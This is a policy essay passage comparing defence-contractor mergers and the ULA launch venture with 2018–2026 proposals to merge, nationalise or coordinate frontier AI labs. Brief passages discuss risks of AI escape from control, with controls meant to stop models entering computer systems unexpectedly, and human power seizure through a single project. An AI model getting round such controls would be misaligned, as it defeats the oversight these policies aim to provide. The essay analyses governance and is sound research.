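The same companies became less innovative compared with others. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) traced the largest contractors of the past two decades back to 1976, when they were 225 separate companies. They counted how often later patents cited the companies' patents and compared this with the average for patents of the same year and technology. In the researchers' summary for Microeconomic Insights, the companies went from about 15% ahead of their peers in 1976 to 15% to 40% behind in 2019. The 2024 paper gives a larger fall, to 60% fewer citations from outside the group than average.

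The contractors patented about as fast as other American companies until the early 1990s and then fell behind. By 2019, the share of their patents in fields new to them was 60% lower than at companies with a similar age and number of patents. They earned $8 of profit for each dollar they spent on research, compared with $5.50 at similar companies.

The decline coincided with the mergers, but it is hard to blame the mergers alone. In the same years, the Pentagon's budget fell, and the most important new technologies increasingly came from civilian software and electronics companies. General Dynamics halved its research spending in the 1990s while it was selling divisions rather than buying them. Howell and colleagues also found a similar decline among small companies that won Air Force research grants, where concentration was not the main problem.

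Howell and colleagues then studied a change in how the Air Force awards those grants. The Air Force had always asked for specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which a small company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and companies that scored above a cut-off received grants. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were nearly alike, so any later difference between them was probably due to the grant.

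Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting a further, non-grant contract from the Pentagon by 11 percentage points, where the average was 17%. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of getting a patent by 9. Winning a conventional competition had no such effects, though it made a company more likely to win another grant. The open competitions attracted younger companies, but this does not fully explain why the open competitions were more successful, since they also helped companies that had applied for conventional grants before.

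Anduril, a start-up, got its first government contract this way in 2019. By 2024 it had beaten Boeing and Lockheed Martin for a place in the Air Force's programme to build large combat drones. The Pentagon had therefore been missing useful ideas partly because of how it asked for them, and breaking up the big contractors would not by itself have fixed that.

### Lobbying and jobs

By 1996 Lockheed Martin had about 200,000 employees and facilities in nearly every state. Korb warned that such a company would have enormous political influence. The five largest contractors spent about $60 million on lobbying in 2020. Deutch's memorandum shows that contractors could also get results without going to Congress. Four chief executives had asked for the change, and the officials who granted it told hardly anyone.

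People also move between the companies and the Pentagon. In 2019 the 14 largest contractors employed more than 1,700 people who had left senior or acquisition posts at the Pentagon within the previous five years. Some of this movement is useful, because few other people understand how to buy complex weapons such as submarines. But officials who expect to work for a contractor have a reason to please it, and mergers leave them fewer possible employers.

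The worst known case involved Boeing. In 2002 Darleen Druyun, one of the Air Force's most senior buyers, discussed a job with the company while negotiating a deal worth more than $20 billion for its tanker aircraft. She later admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, and went to prison for nine months. Congress cancelled the deal.

Political influence predated the mergers. Congress stopped Dick Cheney, defence secretary from 1989 to 1993, from cancelling several weapons programmes. The merged companies also sometimes lost. In 2009 the Senate voted to stop buying Lockheed Martin's F-22 fighter after 187 aircraft, although the company had suppliers in more than 40 states. The Pentagon wanted to end the programme and could buy another fighter instead, whereas Congress kept the Space Launch System going when no comparable rocket was available.

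### One launch company, then a rival

The last big combination of the period involved rockets. In 1998 the Air Force had chosen both Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V to launch military satellites. It expected commercial customers to keep both rockets in use, but that market collapsed. The two companies were also fighting in court, because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during the original competition. The Air Force punished Boeing in 2003 by moving seven launches to Lockheed Martin.

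In 2005 the rivals Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed combining their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which they said would save the government $100 million to $150 million a year. The Federal Trade Commission expected it to reduce competition but allowed it in 2006, because the Defense Department considered reliable access to space more important. ULA would keep both rockets so that a fault in one would not leave the military unable to launch, an arrangement similar to the Manhattan Project's pursuit of parallel routes to the same goal within one organisation.

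The arrangement was reliable but expensive. By the end of October 2015, ULA had completed 100 launches without losing a satellite. The government paid it around $1 billion a year to keep its staff and launch sites ready, on top of the price of each rocket. In 2014 ULA said its average price was about $225 million a launch, while Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, told the Senate that the true figure was about $380 million. The difference depends largely on how one divides the yearly payment among launches.

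SpaceX had sued in 2005 to prevent the joint venture and lost. In 2014 it sued again because the Air Force had ordered 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition. The two sides settled, and in May 2015 the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 for military launches. The next year SpaceX won a contract to launch a navigation satellite for $83 million, which the Air Force said was about 40% less than it had expected to pay. ULA did not bid. By the end of 2016 ULA was advertising its smallest Atlas V for about $109 million and developing a cheaper rocket, Vulcan, to replace both of its old ones.

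Competition lowered prices somewhat less than these figures suggest. Navigation satellites are fairly easy to launch, and NASA had helped pay for Falcon 9. In 2020 SpaceX charged the military $316 million for a single difficult launch, which included new facilities. SpaceX was also less reliable at first, losing a cargo ship bound for the space station in 2015 and a commercial satellite on the launch pad in 2016.

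Even so, ULA's prices are hard to reconcile with the theory that a dominant buyer can restrain a monopoly. The government was ULA's main customer throughout, but it had to launch its satellites and had no other company to launch them until 2015. The government's bargaining position improved when SpaceX, which had grown through NASA contracts and commercial launches, offered an alternative. The Department of Defense still listed only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as suppliers of launch vehicles in 2020, perhaps because it counted only single-use rockets. In April 2025 the Space Force divided its next 54 major launches among three companies, giving 28 to SpaceX, 19 to ULA and 7 to Blue Origin.

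## Proposals to merge AI labs, 2018 to December 2026

The American defence companies merged because their main customer was buying less. AI labs have grown quickly, and most people who want to combine them fear that competition makes the labs careless or that China will overtake them.

OpenAI made an early offer of this kind in its April 2018 charter, when it was still a non-profit. The charter warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter cites no precedent and does not specify who would own the result. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival qualified, so the promise commits it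 to very little.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board approached Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, about replacing Altman and combining the companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. Earlier that year Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon afterwards led the British government's AI taskforce, had proposed that researchers build the most powerful systems in one isolated, highly secure facility and that governments outlaw attempts to build them elsewhere.

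### Manhattan or Apollo

The best-known version of the idea is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The labs, the big cloud-computing companies and the government might form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for much of the hardware. Companies could turn to civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed. Aschenbrenner compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but this time Congress would be told about it and the Senate would confirm the key officials.

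Some of his models don't suit his proposal. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are still rivals, so their contracts show how a government can direct an industry without merging it. He also wants to bring in allies under something like the wartime Quebec Agreement with Britain, an agreement that Congress overrode three years later.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies, but its plan would have left the companies separate and under their existing owners.

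*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) responded to the commission by proposing a public, civilian programme like Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's chief AI officer. They calculate that Apollo's share of GDP would now come to about $100 billion a year. They argue that a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI as they came to distrust nuclear power, and would draw the United States into a contest to build power stations and data centres, which China does very fast. Under their plan, the government would fund technical approaches that companies neglect and help small businesses adopt AI, but would not merge the labs.

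Apollo is a weaker precedent for this plan than they suggest. The plan has seven aims, from safety research to new power stations and diplomacy with China, whereas Apollo had one. They also credit Apollo with helping to start the commercial launch industry, but NASA did more for that industry with the fixed payments it began offering in 2006.

Some looser proposals call for a SEMATECH for AI, which would let the labs share some research, usually on safety or security, while each kept its own models and customers. Others call for an Airbus for AI, usually meaning a company that several European or other middle-sized countries would back together because none could catch up with the American labs alone. Like the original Airbus, it would be a new competitor.

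### Public ownership

By 2026 much of the argument was about who should own the labs. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in April Altman proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth from AI. By July he was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

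Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on 2 June, when he announced a bill for a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. A public fund would then give Americans votes, board seats and dividends. Three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Lichtenberg argues that buying a stake in OpenAI could amount to a bailout, because the company expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

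Public stakes would leave the labs as separate companies, but large stakes could still weaken competition. Suppose a government fund owns half of each of two rival labs, and one takes a dollar of profit from the other. The fund gains 50 cents on one holding and loses 50 cents on the other, so it has no reason to want them to compete for that dollar. If it voted its shares with that in mind, the labs might compete less. A 5% stake would give the government much less influence.

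In August, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors gave up on them and they ran out of money. They point out that models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Under their proposal, public bodies like the national laboratories would develop the models, and utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water or electricity. Public ownership would also end rival training runs that mostly duplicate each other.

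Pay is a weak point in this plan. Schneier and Sanders think the labs are worth saving in large part for their talented researchers, yet they would match salaries to civil service pay and let anyone who objected leave. Those who left could join labs that were still private. Public ownership also does not require a merger, as the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore showed.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued in October that the state should take over the labs without waiting for them to fail, because a few oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he meant a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. In the French nationalisations of the 1980s, by contrast, the state paid the owners heavily. Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production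 Act to nationalise the labs.

Confiscating the labs would take at least a new law, and probably compensation as well. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first, but its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

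### Why one lab might be safer

The most convincing argument for merging is that it would give the leading lab more time to fix safety problems. Suppose that lab is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and a year ahead of any Chinese lab. If it stops for more than three months to fix a safety problem, the American rival overtakes it. A merged American lab could stop for up to a year, and its owner could make that decision alone. Separate labs could agree to pause together, but each would have to check that the others had stopped, and the agreement might be illegal.

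Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement in July asking the government to help build tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that no chief executive or non-profit board should control AI much more intelligent than people, because he expects it to be a decisive weapon. He argues that democracies restrain their armed forces through laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by giving several companies their own nuclear weapons. He adds that the labs' special governing arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to the failed dismissal of Altman. He would also pool the labs' chips, and he believes that only a government could keep foreign spies out.

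He claims that start-ups racing each other would handle a crisis worse than a government would, though he is not confident that a government would handle one well. His claim is plausible if AI becomes as powerful as he expects within a year or two, because regulators would have little time to learn, but less plausible if progress is slower.

### Why the balance is unclear

The fullest reply is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They expect a single project to reduce racing among Western labs, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it might still race each other, and regulation could slow separate labs too. Competition also does some good, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

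The effect on China is harder to predict. In the example above, the merged lab can pause for a year only if its lead stays at a year. Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably respond to an American merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models. Bureaucracy might slow the merged project. Its leaders might also find it politically difficult to stop, because they would have justified the merger as necessary to beat China.

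Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western lab would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. The project would work closely with the government and have less reason to sell its best models, so a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. At worst, that group could use it to seize permanent control of the country. The project's designers could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But this rule would be less reliable than competition, because a government can abandon its own rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

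Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but he expects it from a chief executive. He trusts the constitution to restrain whoever controls the AI, whereas Hadshar and Davidson put more trust in rivals. The history of the atomic monopoly offers some support for both views. No president used the monopoly to seize power, but the congressional committee meant to oversee the programme became its patron.

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation failed to restrain separate labs. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept most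 of their reasoning and still favour a merger.

They think good design matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, and would have to give private companies access to models almost as good as its best. Separate labs could instead need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

### Whether a merger is inevitable

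Aschenbrenner believes that a government project is inevitable and should therefore start early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be better if the project were inevitable, but they doubt that it is.

Rising costs are one reason to expect a single project, because eventually only one lab might be able to afford the next model. Suppose a model costs C to train and total sales of AI are R. If n labs share the sales equally, each covers its training cost as long as

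R / n > C, or R > nC.

If training costs $100 billion and total sales are $250 billion, the market can support two labs but not three. Higher training costs reduce the number of labs, but they lead to a monopoly only when total sales are less than twice the cost of training. This calculation somewhat overstates how many labs can survive, because competition between two labs would lower prices and reduce total sales.

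The leading lab might also use AI to speed up its research until nobody could catch up. Hadshar and Davidson would prevent this through outside oversight and by requiring the lab to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The lab might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. The government will certainly want a large role for national security reasons, but it can get one through contracts and partnerships.

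American officials have continued to use nuclear comparisons for AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for example, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs time to deal with AI's dangers. A nuclear weapon does harm soon after one leader orders its use, whereas an AI model does harm later, when people with access to it misuse it.

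She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument about command, because putting the labs under the president would replace several powerful executives with that one official.

Adam Thierer makes a broader objection in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every technological revolution brings calls for central control or even state ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but some have had merit, including the one that led Congress to put atomic weapons under state ownership.

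### Pressure and cooperation

So far the American government has relied more on pressure than on ownership. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He instead declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release.

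Trump had also announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025, in an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission connects the supercomputers and scientific data of the Energy Department's laboratories. Private labs take part as partners and keep their own models, so it mostly pools government property.

The labs have cooperated on safety but pooled few resources. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety research and information about threats. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Los Alamos and Livermore similarly reviewed each other's weapons, but the federal government owned both laboratories and could require them to do so.

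### The antitrust dispute

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day, 12 September. Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption.

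On 18 September, four paying subscribers to the chatbots of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the companies in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs call the exchange an illegal agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They cite the employees' statement from July as an early sign of coordination. They do not object to each lab slowing down by itself, or to the labs asking the government for an exemption.

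A merger would avoid this complaint. Antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing on how fast to improve their products, but a single company can generally improve its own as slowly as it likes. Four merged labs could therefore pause without a waiver. However, the authorities would first have to approve the merger, which would end competition between the labs on price and quality as well as speed. A waiver for safety talks would be a much smaller exception, closer to the 1984 law on joint research.

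An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages labs from working together on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed the slowdown. A leading company may gain from a pause that keeps everyone in place. If the government grants a waiver, someone outside the labs will need to check that their conversations are about safety.

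Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Amodei tried again in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

### The White House accord

The administration preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

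The companies agreed on dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that these controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent committee of directors review their compliance by then. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) points out that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

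These steps have rough precedents in the earlier consolidations, but none of them merges two labs.

| Step | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | The Army's direction of private contractors in the Manhattan Project | DuPont and the other contractors agreed to take part, while Anthropic refused the military's terms |
| Talk of equity stakes | The British government's shares in ICL | Britain bought into one merged company, while the American stakes would be in several rivals |
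| Genesis Mission | The assembly of NASA from bodies that already lived on public money | NASA took over staff and sites, while the Energy Department already owns its laboratories |
| Frontier Model Forum | SEMATECH | The labs share much less, and Congress does not pay half |
| Amodei's request for a waiver | The 1984 law on joint research | Congress passed that law, but nobody has granted the waiver |
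| Auditors under the accord | The outside safety panel that advised NASA after the Apollo 1 fire | Congress created the panel, while the labs hire their own auditors |

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but the purchase did not reduce the number of competing AI labs because SpaceX was mainly a rocket and satellite company.

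## Where the cases fail as guides to cost, innovation and politics

Governments paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo because no private investor would. The companies building AI data centres already spend a larger share of American GDP than either programme did at its peak, so the need for public funding is a weaker reason to merge AI labs than it was to centralise work on the bomb or the Moon rocket.

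### Private money on a public scale

According to the Congressional Research Service, spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. NASA as a whole took about 0.8%. For 2026, Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Together, that is up to $740 billion, or about 2.3% of a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

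This figure is too high for a fair comparison because it includes spending on warehouses, ordinary computing and sites abroad. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, assumes that about 70% of such companies' capital spending is in the United States. That would leave about $520 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. The national accounts suggest a lower figure. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that American businesses spent 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. If other computing stayed at its old level, AI accounts for the extra 1.2% of GDP. Even this lower estimate is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

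The spending may keep growing. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that it will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it a larger investment boom than the American canals, railways or highways. He estimates that a single campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $36 billion in today's money, according to TechRadar. Most frontier AI spending goes to large industrial facilities, as it did in the bomb programme, so critics go too far when they dismiss the comparison because AI is software.

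A merged lab would not need all of this, since much of the capacity serves other customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the other four spent in proportion to the compute they had at the end of 2025, the five would spend a total of about $175 billion, or a little over 0.5% of GDP. A merged lab's bill would thus be about as large, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project's, but customers and investors are already paying it.

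They might stop, because of the four companies above and SpaceX, only Microsoft generated more cash than it invested in the third quarter of 2026. If investors lost confidence, the government might have to rescue an existing industry, as Britain did when it guaranteed ICL's loans in 1981. Public money could also pay for work that earns no return, such as safety research that every developer can use, but neither a rescue nor this kind of work requires a merger.

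### What pooling compute would gain

Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that putting American AI compute under one organisation would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. The reasoning is simple enough to repeat with newer figures. Suppose that the largest lab's compute normally grows g-fold each year, so that after t years it has gᵗ times as much as today. A merger that gives it k times as much at once takes it to the point where gᵗ = k. Solving for t gives

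t = ln k / ln g.

The merged lab gains these t years only once. After that its compute grows from a higher starting point at the usual rate.

Epoch AI put k at 4 to 5. With g at about 4, the gain is 12 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) suggests a slightly smaller gain. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.62 million. Together they had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, so merging all five would have gained about 11 months.

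| What the merged lab controls | k | g | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute | 1.7 | 4 | 4 to 5 months |
| All five labs' compute | 3.5 | 4 | 11 months |
| All five labs' compute, if growth slows | 3.5 | 2 | 22 months |
| Every AI chip the five largest cloud companies own | 8 | 4 | 18 months |

These inputs are rough. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that labs rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch often has to estimate from electricity use and spending. Google DeepMind may have had as many as 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which would lower k to 2.8 and the gain to nine months. But an older forecast, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), gives a similar answer. His estimated shares for the end of 2024 imply a k of about 3.4, and he expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the gain is one year.

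Because the gain depends on a logarithm, taking more compute helps less and less. In the last row of the table, the government seizes all the AI chips of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice the compute the five labs used, but seizing it would gain only seven more months and would cut off many other customers.

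Pooling compute becomes more valuable if compute growth slows. Epoch AI expects it to slow because each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, while building a new chip factory takes four or five years. If compute only doubled each year, merging the five labs would gain 22 months.

But the merger itself could slow growth. Suppose it reduces the yearly growth from g to h. The merged lab then remains ahead of where the largest separate lab would have been for

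ln k / ln(g / h)

years. With k at 3.5, a fall from fourfold to threefold growth would use up the advantage in a little over four years, and a fall to twofold growth in less than two. SpaceX, Amazon and the others are building quickly partly because they fear losing to each other, so such a fall is plausible.

The formula also covers only chips. Labs test new methods on small models before they risk a large training run, and extra chips shorten this work only up to a point. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected. Reorganising several thousand people would cause months of delay. China might respond by speeding up its own programme, and then the merged lab would reach each stage sooner without being any further ahead.

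The past cases also omit some possible gains from merging AI labs. If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the useful compute is worth another six months. Pooling research secrets might achieve this if the combined methods needed half as much compute as the leading lab's own. The merged lab could also free up compute by no longer serving customers, who used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

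A merger of labs would not automatically bring their chips under one owner. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The merged lab would inherit leases from companies that compete with each other, and one of them, Google, also runs a lab. Anthropic also relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google, while OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia's. Software that runs well on one kind of chip needs work before it runs well on another.

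Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that a full national project could, by the end of 2027, reach the scale of training otherwise expected at the end of the decade, a gain of more than a year. But the project would also have about $244 billion of investment a year and government help with electricity. American companies now invest far more than that by themselves, and a government can give priority to a power station without merging the labs that will use it.

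### Duplicated work and rival ideas

Five labs that hide their results from each other must repeat a lot of work. A merger could eliminate the final training of four frontier models, but that is the smaller part of their cost. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that other labs show the same pattern. The saving therefore depends mainly on how often the labs repeat each other's experiments. The labs keep their experiments secret, especially the failures, but the overlap may well be large, since the members of SEMATECH discovered that they had been guarding many of the same trade secrets.

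The best argument against pooling research comes from the origins of today's chatbots. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it to build its GPT models and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had the staff and the chips, and had already built chatbots, but it hesitated to release them to the public. If Google had owned OpenAI, the same caution might have delayed the GPT models and ChatGPT.

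Some people would have welcomed such a delay, so this argument concerns speed and variety, not necessarily public benefit. The example also depended on Google publishing its discovery. Labs now publish much less about their best models, so a neglected idea is more likely to reach a competitor through a researcher who believes in it and changes jobs than through a paper. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI to pursue their own approach to safety. A merger of all the labs would leave such people with fewer places to go.

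AI systems could partly make up for the loss of independent teams. One example is coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use was recently doubling about every month. The Manhattan Project could not create more physicists, but a lab with enough compute can run thousands more agents and try directions that its staff would not have time for.

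A merged lab would still have to choose among research ideas. Dean expected the leading company to devote about 35% of its compute to experiments by the end of 2027, so whoever allocates that compute would decide which ideas get a proper test. Thousands of copies of one model may also overlook the same possibilities because they had the same training, and adding more copies would not fix this. A merged lab could guard against it by keeping two or three separately trained models and giving the teams behind them separate budgets. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar arrangement with Los Alamos and Livermore, but only because the Air Force and Congress forced it to accept what looked like wasteful duplication.

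### Two mergers of AI labs

In April 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. It had started Google Brain in California in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. The two groups had built separate language models and competed for the same chips. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, took charge of the combined organisation, Google DeepMind, which released its first Gemini model in December 2023.

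This was much faster than at ICL, which took six years to offer customers a common range of computers. One reason is that labs replace their models every few months anyway, so a merged lab can combine its efforts in the next one. Another is that people instruct models mostly in ordinary language. A business that changes models has to retest and adjust its software, but it seldom has to rewrite everything, as ICL's customers would have had to. The European computer mergers are therefore too pessimistic a guide to how long it would take to combine two labs' products.

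Google's merger was an easy case, though, because both groups already had the same owner and the same kind of chips, and neither had a large business of its own to protect. The merged lab also still had rivals. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents but still in contention. Nobody can tell from this case how the two groups would have done separately, or whether a merged lab with no strong competitor would have moved as quickly.

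SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 combined an AI lab with a rocket and satellite company that had ample access to capital. SpaceX expected to make capital investments of up to $88 billion in 2026. Before the purchase, xAI was the only major specialist lab that owned most of the compute it used. By May it had agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and part of a second, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX later rented capacity to Google too.

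It is too early to judge what the purchase did for xAI's research. The rental is more informative because it moved a large amount of compute from one lab to a competitor by contract. For Anthropic, the additional 300,000 H100 equivalents equaled about two months of growth at the fourfold rate. Labs can therefore get part of the benefit of pooling by renting chips on the market whenever one of them can use the chips better than their owner can.

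### Who could hold down a merged lab's prices

Carril and Duggan thought the Pentagon's buyer power had kept weapons prices down after the defence mergers. No single customer has comparable power over the AI labs; OpenAI alone has about a billion users. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that consumers and firms are adopting AI quickly, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

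A customer who dislikes one lab's prices can now switch to another. If the leading Western labs merged, customers would still have Chinese models and models whose weights anyone can download. These are not far behind, so they would limit what the merged lab could charge for routine work, but customers might have no alternative for the most difficult tasks. The merged lab would have some reason to keep prices low while trying to win over firms that do not yet use AI, but this reason would weaken as those firms came to depend on it.

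Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms in February 2026 shows how little the American government can achieve as a customer. Refusing would have been much harder for a contractor that got most of its income from the Pentagon. A national project that sold only to the government would make the government the dominant buyer again. But the government was also United Launch Alliance's dominant buyer, and the company's prices fell only after SpaceX offered an alternative.

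A merged lab would itself be a powerful buyer. OpenAI and Anthropic have been bidding against each other for compute, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Merging them would end that bidding, but the saving would probably be modest because the cloud companies have many other customers for scarce chips.

A merged lab would have much more power over researchers. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered enormous pay packages to attract leading researchers from other labs. If the West had only one frontier lab, that lab could pay researchers less because they would have no close rival to join.

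This would also remove a check on the lab's leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board gave way. The threat was effective because Microsoft had offered them jobs. But the employees used their power to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee the company, and many held shares whose value depended on the outcome. The freedom to leave can therefore protect a popular chief executive from dismissal, as well as protecting staff who object to what a lab is doing.

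### A programme with no obvious end

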